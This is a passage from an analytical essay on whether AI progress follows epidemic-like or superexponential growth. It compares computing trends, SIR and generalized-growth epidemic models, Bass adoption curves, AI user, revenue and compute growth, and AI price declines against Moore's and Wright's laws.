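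Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and Juan Pablo Gonzales tested such claims statistically in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six data series on computing speed, data storage and data transmission, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time for all six series, which were each consistent with a shrinking one.

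A single exponential doesn't fit, but one whose growth rate changed at some point still might. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical parts. Such a break could produce the falling doubling times by itself. Kremer and Hanson disagree over the same question, but the data on computing are much better.

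Whichever description was right, the acceleration did not last. If Kurzweil's trend had continued, computing per dollar would have been doubling about every eight months by 2025. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, found a doubling time of two and a half years across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Kurzweil had also expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, an estimate of the human brain's capacity, by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. Kurzweil's forecast was nearly 400 times higher per dollar. The gap is smaller, though still present, for the less precise arithmetic that AI models use.

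Growth in hard disk density also slowed. Manufacturers roughly doubled density every year around 2000, but increased it by less than 20% a year for most of the 2010s.

Heat was the main reason processor speeds levelled off. For three decades, smaller transistors had also run faster and used less power, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip and raise its speed without overheating it. In the mid-2000s, current leaking through the tiny transistors ended this. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, but clock speeds stayed at a few gigahertz.

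### Where the feedback failed

Population, world output and computing all accelerated for generations, each with a plausible feedback loop behind it. None came close to a singularity. Growth slowed but did not collapse when one part of the loop weakened and the rest kept working. People kept having ideas after they stopped having large families, and engineers kept shrinking transistors after smaller ones stopped running faster.

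People often worried about the wrong limit. In the 1960s the public debate was about food, and hardly anyone expected parents to end the population explosion by choosing to have fewer children. Such a change could not have been predicted by extrapolating the curve, which contains no information about the separate links behind the growth. Monitoring those links would have helped more, since birth rates were falling long before the population dropped below von Foerster's curve, and chip designers were struggling with heat before growth in computing per dollar slowed.

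How long these accelerations lasted depends on whether we count years or doublings. Human population followed its steep hyperbola for nearly three centuries, but it grew less than tenfold between 1693 and 1993, which is little more than three doublings. By Nordhaus's estimates, computing performance has improved at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand, or about 40 doublings. A process that doubles every few months could therefore complete as many doublings in a year or two as human population did in its whole hyperbolic era. We could infer little from such a short record about how long the process's own feedback will last.

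## Does AI spread the way an epidemic does?

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, compared talk of an AI slowdown with the early reaction to COVID-19. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he said that politicians and journalists dismissed the pandemic long after the exponential trend had made its scale obvious, and that people who thought AI was stalling were repeating the mistake. He expected that by mid-2026 models would complete tasks that take a person a full eight-hour working day, and METR's time horizons passed eight hours early that year.

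Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and daily life everywhere was about three weeks from changing. Shumer, who runs the start-up OthersideAI, inferred that AI would change most office work as much as it had already changed programming, perhaps within one to five years. He therefore argued that the biggest advantage anyone could have was to be early, by using the best tools every day and building up savings.

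Both writers were mainly warning against reacting late. The comparison also suggests that AI grows for the same reasons as an epidemic. That is a stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on how epidemics grow.

### From one case to an epidemic

The speed of an epidemic depends on two numbers. The reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects on average. The generation time is how long one infection takes to cause the next. If every case causes two more after five days, one case leads to two new cases on day 5, four on day 10 and 1,024 on day 50. With a generation time of two and a half days, the same reproduction number would lead to more than a million new cases on day 50.

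Growth stays exponential only while both numbers stay constant. The reproduction number can't, because an epidemic uses up the people it can infect. The SIR model, the standard description of this process, divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people, the last group being those who have recovered, died or otherwise stopped spreading the disease. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, T is the average infectious period, and R0 is the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible, then

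dS/dt = −(R0/T) · S · I, and dI/dt = (R0 · S − 1) · I/T.

Each infected person has R0/T contacts a day that could pass on the disease, but only a share S of them are with susceptible people. So each case causes R0 · S new ones over the infectious period. The −1 in the second equation accounts for the infected person's own recovery.

Suppose that R0 is 2 and the infectious period is five days.

| Share still susceptible | New infections per case | Daily growth rate of infected people | Doubling time |
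|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 20% | 3.5 days |
| 90% | 1.8 | 16% | 4.3 days |
| 75% | 1.5 | 10% | 6.9 days |
| 60% | 1.2 | 4% | 17 days |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0% | – |

The first doubling takes 3.5 days rather than five because some people infect others soon after catching the disease, and those new cases can start spreading it sooner. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends quickly estimating the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate, which gives 3.6 days here.

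The share of the population infected at one time peaks at about 15%, when half the population has caught the disease. People continue to catch it as the epidemic shrinks, and about 80% have had it by the end. As on a logistic curve, the growth rate falls from the start, but only very slightly at first.

### Outbreaks that slow down early

Many real outbreaks slow down long before they run out of people to infect. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2016), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, measured the slowdown with the equation

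dC/dt = k · C^p,

where C is the cumulative number of cases and k and p are fitted to each outbreak. This is the power law for growth again, with the exponent restricted to values between 0 (the same number of new cases every day) and 1 (exponential growth).

Viboud and colleagues fitted the equation to the first three to five generations of 20 outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61. The table shows some of their results and how doubling times would lengthen under each.

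| Outbreak | p, with 95% interval | Each doubling takes longer by |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 (0.91–1.0) | 1% |
| Smallpox, Khulna, 1972 | 0.95 (0.85–1.0) | 4% |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 0.86 (0.68–1.0) | 10% |
| Ebola, Montserrado, 2014 | 0.60 (0.46–0.77) | 32% |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) | 40% |
| HIV/AIDS, Japan, 1985–2012 | 0.50 (0.47–0.54) | 41% |
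| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 0.42 (0.27–0.58) | 49% |
| Ebola, Bomi, 2014 | 0.14 (0–0.37) | 82% |

A likely reason is that people have overlapping contacts. A disease that needs close contact spreads through households and circles of friends, so infected people soon have few uninfected contacts left, even if most of the city has never had the disease. People also become more careful, and health authorities step in. Viboud and colleagues found slow growth especially common among diseases that don't spread through the air. Measles does, but in 1948 most adults were already immune from childhood, which may explain its low exponent.

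The equation caps p at 1, so it cannot detect growth faster than exponential. Errors in the data can therefore only lower the estimate of p for an exponential outbreak, and the average of 0.61 is probably somewhat too low. But the cap can't explain the results for measles or HIV, because their whole intervals lie far below 1.

Small differences in p matter a great deal for forecasts. The equation's solution, which appears in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, is

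C = (k · (1 − p) · t + C0^(1 − p))^(1/(1 − p)),

where C0 is the initial number of cases. Starting from five cases with k = 1.5 per day, an outbreak reaches about 1,050 cases after 50 days if p is 0.46, and about 7,900 if p is 0.62.

The shape of the curve can also depend on the size of the area over which cases are counted. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015 at first looked exponential overall, but *Mathematical epidemiology* describes it as a combination of local outbreaks that each grew more slowly than exponentially. The disease kept spreading to new districts while growth in the earlier ones was already slowing.

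China's first COVID-19 wave shows how badly an exponential forecast can fail. Confirmed cases in mainland China rose from about 330 on 21 January 2020 to more than 17,000 on 2 February, doubling about every two days. At that pace, the count would have passed the country's population in early March, but on 28 March it was about 81,000.

Maier and Brockmann (2020), in *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, found that cases outside Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, grew roughly as time to the power 2.1 from the first reports. That corresponds to p = 0.52. Cases in Hubei grew exponentially for a short time, then as time to the power of about 2.3.

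Fewer contacts alone would not produce such a curve, because they lower the reproduction number but growth stays exponential as long as that number is constant and above 1. Maier and Brockmann therefore extended the SIR model so that curfews and closures steadily remove susceptible people from circulation, while quarantine removes infected ones. When fitted to data from before 12 February, the model underestimated the final count by 4% in Hubei and 7% elsewhere. Many different parameter values fitted about equally well, so the fit is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular value.

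Most other countries had not yet reacted as strongly as China. *Patterns of the COVID-19 pandemic spread around the world* (Komarova, Schang and Wodarz, 2020) examined data from more than 174 countries up to 28 March 2020. Growth was exponential in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and closer to a power of time in Italy and several of its neighbours, where the epidemic had started earlier. Extrapolating an exponential therefore gave a useful warning to countries that had not yet acted, but a very poor forecast for China, which had already acted strongly.

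### Acceleration from adding two exponentials

Case counts can also bend upward on a logarithmic plot without any feedback accelerating growth. In *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*, Eales, de Oliveira Martins and colleagues (2022) used tests of random samples of the population to estimate that, on 7 December 2021, 0.11% of people in England were infected with the new Omicron variant and 1.31% with Delta, which had been steady at that level for about three months. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron with a Doubling Time of 2.0–3.3 Days* put Omicron's doubling time in the United Kingdom at 2.4 days. The table shows what would have happened if Delta had stayed constant and Omicron had kept doubling at that pace.

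| Date | Delta | Omicron | Total | Daily growth rate of total | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | 1.31% | 0.01% | 1.32% | 0.3% | 218 days |
| 7 December | 1.31% | 0.11% | 1.42% | 2.2% | 31 days |
| 14 December | 1.31% | 0.83% | 2.14% | 11.2% | 6.2 days |
| 21 December | 1.31% | 6.27% | 7.58% | 23.9% | 2.9 days |

Omicron cases double every 2.4 days throughout, and Delta cases do not grow at all. But the totals alone make the epidemic appear to be accelerating sharply. A hyperbola through the growth rates of 7 and 14 December would reach infinity less than two days after 14 December.

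The growth rate of a sum is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. The faster part becomes a larger share of the total, so the average moves towards its rate. If the two parts grow at rates g1 and g2, and w is the first part's share of the total, then the total's growth rate rises at the speed

w · (1 − w) · (g1 − g2)^2.

This is positive whenever the two rates differ, so the sum of two such exponentials always bends upward on a logarithmic plot. The growth rate rises fastest when the parts are equally large. It cannot exceed the rate of the faster part, so the acceleration is temporary and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential. An analyst who can separate the parts can see this immediately, but one who has only the total must wait for the growth rate to level off.

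In England, Omicron made up half of all infections by 14 December, a day or two earlier than in this calculation. Its growth then slowed, and it peaked at the end of the month with almost 7% of the population infected. Eales and colleagues estimate that Delta fell below 0.1% by 3 January, partly because both variants drew on the same limited population and Omicron was infecting people Delta would otherwise have reached.

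A long enough succession of faster variants could make the total accelerate without any such upper limit. In a model from Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, every infection has a small chance, m, of producing a variant whose transmission rate is higher by a fixed step, d. Each variant grows exponentially, but in an unlimited population the total reaches infinity after

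(1/d) · ln(1 + 1/m).

That takes 144 days if the step is 0.08 per day and one in 100,000 infections produces a successful mutation. There is no fastest variant to limit the average, as there was with Delta and Omicron.

However, the equations let each variant start growing when it has infected only a tiny fraction of one person. When Halley calculated the time until a real first case, the first new variant took about 198 days on average to appear instead of 77, and the original epidemic would have been over by then. COVID-19 produced a succession of faster-spreading variants, but Halley sees no clear super-exponential growth in the pandemic as a whole and attributes this to lockdowns and vaccines.

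### Adoption by imitation

People do copy one another when they adopt new products, so deployment is where the comparison with an epidemic is closest. Marketing researchers usually describe this process with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969:

dN/dt = (a + b · N/M) · (M − N).

N is the number of people who have adopted the product and M is the number who ever will. The constant a is the rate at which people adopt without having seen others do so, perhaps because of an advertisement, and b measures the strength of imitation. The remaining customers, M − N, correspond to the susceptible people in the SIR model. Adopters never "recover", though, so everyone in the market eventually adopts the product. If a is zero, N follows a logistic curve.

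With a = 0.03 and b = 0.38 per year, which are typical values for consumer goods, 3.6% of the market has adopted the product after one year. The share rises to 8.5% after two years, 15% after three, 23% after four and 33% after five. More new customers adopt the product in each of these years than in the one before, but the total number of customers grows by a smaller factor each year, falling from 2.4 to 1.8, 1.5 and 1.4.

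The fall doesn't depend on these values. Dividing the equation by N gives the growth rate,

a · M/N + b − a − b · N/M,

which goes down as N goes up. In the Bass model, word of mouth can never make the number of users grow faster than exponentially. If it does accelerate, something else has changed, such as the product, its price or the size of the market, or the total combines groups that grow at different rates.

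### Users, revenue, chips and electricity

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The first doubling took about ten months, the second about six and the third about seven and a half. In February 2026 the company reported 900 million. At the pace since October, the next doubling would take more than two years. The growth rate rose in 2024, roughly held for much of 2025 and then dropped sharply.

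A Bass curve with fixed constants cannot produce the speed-up in 2024, but ChatGPT was also improving and gaining features. Some of the later slowdown probably reflects competition. Google reported 400 million monthly users of its Gemini app in May 2025 and 750 million for the end of the year. These figures can't be added to ChatGPT's, which count weekly users, and many people use both products.

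User growth will have to slow in any case, because a service with 900 million users can double only about three more times before it runs out of people. The growth in near-daily use suggests that each person's use of AI can rise further, and companies can also run AI agents that work without a person at the keyboard.

Revenue reflects some of that extra use. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and $20 billion at the end of 2025. It tripled in the first year and grew slightly faster in the second. Over the same period, Anthropic's rose from roughly $0.1 billion to $1 billion and then $9 billion, growing tenfold and then ninefold. Neither company's growth rate changed much over those two years.

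Their combined revenue still accelerated, growing 3.3-fold from $2.1 billion to $7 billion and then 4.1-fold to $29 billion, because, as with Delta and Omicron, a fast-growing company became a larger share of the total. A rising growth rate in the industry's revenue is therefore not by itself evidence of a feedback loop.

In early 2026, however, Anthropic's growth rate rose. The company reported annualised revenue of more than $30 billion in April, over three times the figure from the end of December. At the previous year's pace, revenue would have grown only about 1.7-fold in a quarter. A faster-growing new product could explain this, as could better models attracting more customers. A few months is too short to show lasting acceleration.

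The growth rate of installed computing power seems to be steady or falling slightly. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Its more recent figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year would mean a doubling time of almost nine months, but the two estimates may not cover the same chips. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the installed total must also approach that rate, because chips bought in the past year make up most of the total.

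Data-centre electricity use grows much more slowly. Halley cites it as an example of super-exponential growth, with 197.5 terawatt-hours in 2010, 299 in 2020 and a projected 848 in 2030. These figures imply growth of about 4% a year in the first decade and 11% in the second. But the projections date from before the current AI boom, and three data points can show only that growth sped up once.

More recently, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put data centre electricity consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, after growth of about 12% a year over the previous five years. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026) gives about 485 TWh for 2025, an increase of 17%. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports a projection of 1,000 TWh by 2030, which works out at just under 16% a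 year. The growth rate has risen, but the agency does not expect it to keep rising.

At least part of the rise comes from adding two trends that grow at different rates. In 2025 the agency projected that the electricity use of specialised AI servers would grow by 30% a year and that of conventional servers by 9%. As AI servers take up a larger share of data centres' electricity use, the growth rate of the total rises even if both of these rates stay constant.

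### Why capability is different

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón objects that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, whereas markets, regulation, procurement and organisational inertia all slow AI down. Pavón has a point about adoption, and Shumer also expects regulated industries to adopt AI more slowly. But the contrast is weaker than Pavón suggests, because government action changed the whole shape of China's epidemic. A bigger difference is that people stay at home when they hear infections are rising, while news of rising AI use attracts customers and investors.

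Neither side of that argument explains why AI models become more capable. Developers extend models' time horizons by training new models with more computing power and better methods, not by gaining users. Copying one another's methods helps developers who are behind catch up, but copying alone can't produce a model better than the best existing one. Adoption contributes to capability indirectly by bringing in money for chips and research. The closest parallel to contagion is AI systems helping to build their successors, and Ord borrows the term "generation time" from fields such as epidemiology for the length of that loop.

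Capability also has no counterpart to the susceptible population, so we cannot use the SIR model to predict where it will level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that an epidemic can be forecast from how fast it spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many are susceptible. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why larger models keep getting better. We therefore cannot infer from the S-curves of epidemics that AI capability will level off soon.

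The warning about reacting late applies to anything that grows quickly, whether or not it spreads by contagion. The effect of a delay depends on the doubling time. In the SIR example, the number of infected people grows about 16-fold during a two-week delay. With METR's original seven-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by less than 5% over the same period.

Governments also take much longer to regulate a technology than to close schools. The European Union's AI Act was first proposed in April 2021 and entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. At METR's original rate, the time horizon would have doubled nearly six times in that period, growing about 50-fold. In early 2020, infections doubled four times if a government took two weeks to respond.

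Kucharski suggests that people write down what they expect from an exponential trend and later compare it with what happened. Schrittwieser's forecast of eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 was specific enough to test this way, and it came true early. Shumer's range of one to five years for the disruption of office work is much harder to test because it could not be clearly wrong before 2031.

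## Is AI getting cheaper faster than earlier technologies did?

Roodman found that the price of AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That is a fall of about 47% a quarter, or a halving every 3.2 months.

Roodman's five benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath (a collection of very hard mathematics problems) and chess puzzles. The cheapest way to reach a given score can use any model on sale at the time, set to reason for any length. The cost of answering a question is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token, so a model with expensive tokens can still be the cheapest if it answers briefly. Roodman and Bye report that prices fell 50–52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) on the mathematics problems and 39–43% a quarter (seven- to tenfold a year) on the game puzzles.

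The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna is about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because it starts close to when models first reached that score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove that premium.

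For any one level of performance, the time it takes the price to halve lengthens from about two months to more than five, so the decline is slower than exponential. The average rate of decline across levels stays high because developers keep reaching new levels, whose prices are still in the early period of rapid decline. A study that covers mostly recent levels will therefore find a faster decline than one that covers mostly old levels.

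### DNA, computers, batteries and electricity

Roodman and Bye compare how long the costs of different technologies take to halve. By this measure, they calculate that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024. That is 6.6 halvings in 33 years, or one every five years, which is about 18 times AI's halving time of 3.2 months. The other halving times in the table follow from the same kind of ratio.

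| Technology | Halving time | Fall per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 3.2 months | 92% | 2023–2026 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 months | 47% | more than two decades |
| Computing | 19 months | 35% | 1940–2001 |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years | 13% | 1991–2024 |
| Electricity | 15 years | 5% | the century to 1973 |

The periods being compared differ greatly in length, and an average over decades hides much faster stretches. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $7.1 million in October 2007 and $340,000 a year later. That 21-fold fall was faster than AI's average. Laboratories had just switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. The decline slowed after the switch, and in the ten years from 2012 the cost fell only about 15-fold. AI's record is short enough that all of it could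 be part of a similar burst.

The computing series, by contrast, ends in 2001, before growth in computing per dollar slowed, so more recent data would make AI's lead larger.

The units also differ. The computing series gives the price of a calculation, while AI prices are for a result, which better software can reach with fewer calculations. Programs for ordinary computers also became more efficient over those decades, but the price of a calculation doesn't include those gains. Part of the faster fall in AI prices therefore comes from counting software improvements that the computing series leaves out.

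Nils Lehr raised a different objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary: AI companies are losing money, so investors may be paying for some of the fall in prices. But a subsidy only speeds up the decline if it is growing. For subsidies alone to produce a 13-fold annual fall, a company that started at break-even would have to cut its prices to 8% of its costs after one year and 0.6% after two. Subsidies can explain some of the fall in a given year, but not a rate like Roodman's over several years.

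### Why other estimates are lower

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how the cost changed at equal performance, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. They had only 13 data points for software engineering, too few to rule out the possibility that prices stayed flat or rose.

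Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the causes. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore treated the faster fall across all models as a sign of shrinking profit margins, and divided the remainder by the yearly improvement in hardware. Their figures imply roughly

5.3 = 1.2 (margins) × 1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

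for GPQA Diamond, and 11.7 = 2.5 × 1.4 × 3.3 for mathematics. Algorithms contribute about a threefold fall on both, and nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from margins. "Algorithms" here covers everything left over, including better training data and small models that learn from the outputs of large ones.

A much lower estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and fitted the equation

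log price = α + β · capability + δ(month).

The term δ(month) tracks the price of a token over time for models of equal capability, a measure economists call a hedonic price index. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

That fall comes mostly from new models. Companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and an index that followed only those models would have fallen by 7% a year. The largest monthly drop came in September 2025, when the cheap GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini entered the data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes the same pattern. It gives more weight to models that process more tokens, and puts the fall at 71% a year from February 2024 to October 2026.

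Zhu's index falls more slowly than Roodman's partly because it averages over all models on sale, including ones that hardly anyone uses, whereas Roodman's follows the cheapest. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a version of Zhu's index fell about sevenfold in a year when unweighted and 22-fold when weighted by use. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they show that the choice of models alone can make Zhu's index fall as fast as Roodman's.

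Zhu's index also doesn't account for models needing fewer tokens to give the same answer. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and did not establish a decline. But Zhu had token counts only from mid-2026, applied them to every earlier month, and covered 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu acknowledges that this cannot test Roodman's result.

Leaked test questions are a problem for both, because if cheap new models were trained on the questions, the price of a given score falls faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall from 40% to 29% a year, and the 95% interval then included no fall.

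In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers, without holding capability constant, and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. For flagship models, an exponential curve explained only 3% of the variation, because developers charged high premiums for new reasoning models. However, the tiers are largely price bands, with economy models below $0.50 per million input tokens and flagships above $5. A model that becomes much cheaper drops into a lower tier, so the fall within each tier understates the overall fall.

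| Source | What gets cheaper | Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a set score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at equal performance | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6–5.2 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | A token at equal capability, weighted by use | February 2024–October 2026 | 3.4-fold | 6.7 months |
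| Du | A token from an economy model | 2020–2026 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Zhu | A token at equal capability, unweighted | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who needs a fixed standard of work and switches to the cheapest adequate model each time a new one appears. A firm that stays with the same model sees almost none of that price drop. Zhu's index covers the market as a whole, and its fall of 1.7-fold a year is still faster than that of the computing series between 1940 and 2001.

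### Is the fall speeding up?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching various earlier models was falling ninefold to 900-fold a year. It warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. The 900-fold rate matches its data for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. The price of matching that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens within seven months of the model's release in May 2024. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell even further, from $60 to $0.07, but over almost three years, or about tenfold a year.

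This apparent acceleration could be real, or it could come from the ageing effect that Roodman and Bye found. In 2025 the figures for the newest levels covered only their steep early phase, while those for older levels also included their slower later years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

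A fairer test compares prices the same length of time after each performance level was first reached. The next table uses Epoch AI's data to show how far the price per million tokens had fallen eight months after each of three OpenAI models set a new level. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes.

| Level set by | Starting price | GPQA Diamond, eight months later | Chatbot Arena, eight months later |
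|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $37.50 | $15 (2.5-fold) | $15 (2.5-fold) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | $15 | $6 (2.5-fold) | $2.19 (7-fold) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $7.50 | $0.12 (62-fold) | $0.48 (16-fold) |

When levels are compared at the same age, the price of the newest one fell fastest on both tests, so the decline did speed up in 2024. How much it sped up is much less certain, because the 62-fold fall depends on a single small model, Microsoft's Phi 4. Without that model, the fall would be about 16-fold, as on Chatbot Arena.

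A statistical test also finds a break in Du's data in May 2024. That month, GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model at $0.14. Du concludes that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The test overstates the strength of the evidence, because Du tried many dates and chose the one with the largest break, but the date agrees with Epoch AI's prices.

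Evidence for further acceleration since then is weak. In the 18 months after GPT-4's release, the price per token of matching its GPQA Diamond score fell 288-fold. The 725-fold fall after January 2025 is larger but measures cost per question, so the two are not strictly comparable. The whole decline in Zhu's index happened in 2025, with no fall between January and July 2026. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. When prices fall in steps like these, the decline will seem to accelerate or stall depending on when the measurement starts and ends.

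CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, claims that a given level of AI capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier and that the decline is accelerating. A 30-fold annual fall lies between Roodman's average and his rate for newly reached levels, so a sample of levels reached fairly recently would produce it without any acceleration.

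### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Researchers who study technology costs use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls exponentially with time.

Wright's law relates cost to experience instead. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total number built. In general,

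C = B · X^(−w),

where X is cumulative output (everything produced so far), B is a constant and w sets how fast producers learn. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), and a 20% fall per doubling means that w is 0.32.

If cumulative output doubles every T years, substituting X = X0 · 2^(t/T) gives

C = C0 · 2^(−wt/T),

where C0 is the starting cost. This is Moore's law with a halving time of T/w. With Wright's 20% and output that doubles every year, the cost halves every 3.1 years.

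The cost falls exponentially only if cumulative output grows exponentially. Suppose a factory has made 100 aeroplanes and builds another 100 every year. Its cumulative output doubles after one year, again after two more and again after another four. These three doublings take seven years, whereas they would take three if output kept doubling every year, so the cost falls more and more slowly. If cumulative output instead grew hyperbolically, reaching infinity on a finite date, the cost would fall faster than exponentially and reach zero on that date.

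Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. Output had grown roughly exponentially for most of the technologies, which makes the two laws' predictions nearly the same.

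Farmer and François Lafond asked how wrong such forecasts usually are in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They used Moore's law with random shocks and tested it on 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, if a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data and extrapolates it τ years ahead, the variance of the error (in logarithms) is proportional to

τ + τ^2/m.

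The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. For a forecast five years ahead, the sum is 10 with five years of data and 5.4 with 60 years. The typical forecast error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so AI's short record alone makes the error about 36% larger than for an equally volatile technology with 60 years of data. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to fluctuate more, which makes AI prices even harder to forecast.

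Learning at Wright's rate could not explain Roodman's result. At 20% per doubling, a 13-fold fall in one year would require cumulative output to double about 11.5 times, or grow nearly 3,000-fold, in that year. The fall in AI hardware costs looks much more ordinary. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, and the computing power of the chips in use has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. Together these imply a fall of 23% per doubling, close to Wright's figure for aeroplanes. Most of the unusual speed must therefore come from algorithms and competition, and neither depends on the number of chips made in the way that Wright's law assumes.

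### What is becoming more expensive

The cost of always using the best available model has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks grows 3- to 18-fold a year. The range is wide because only five to seven models set a new record on each benchmark. Costs can rise even as tokens become cheaper, since larger models that reason for longer use far more computing per answer. In their example, prices fall tenfold, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at its highest setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

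Some of the apparent progress in capability therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the best models improved 48% faster than models at a constant cost. The difference was only 14% for competition mathematics and 12% for software engineering.

Training costs are rising too. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A developer that doesn't need the largest model can spend far less. Du estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost $340 million and training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.4 million. DeepSeek's model cost less mainly because it required less than a hundredth of the computation.

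More recent figures cover both training models and running them for customers. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The cost of running the best models cannot grow 18-fold a year for long if computing budgets grow only three- or fourfold, unless developers run those models on fewer and fewer tasks.

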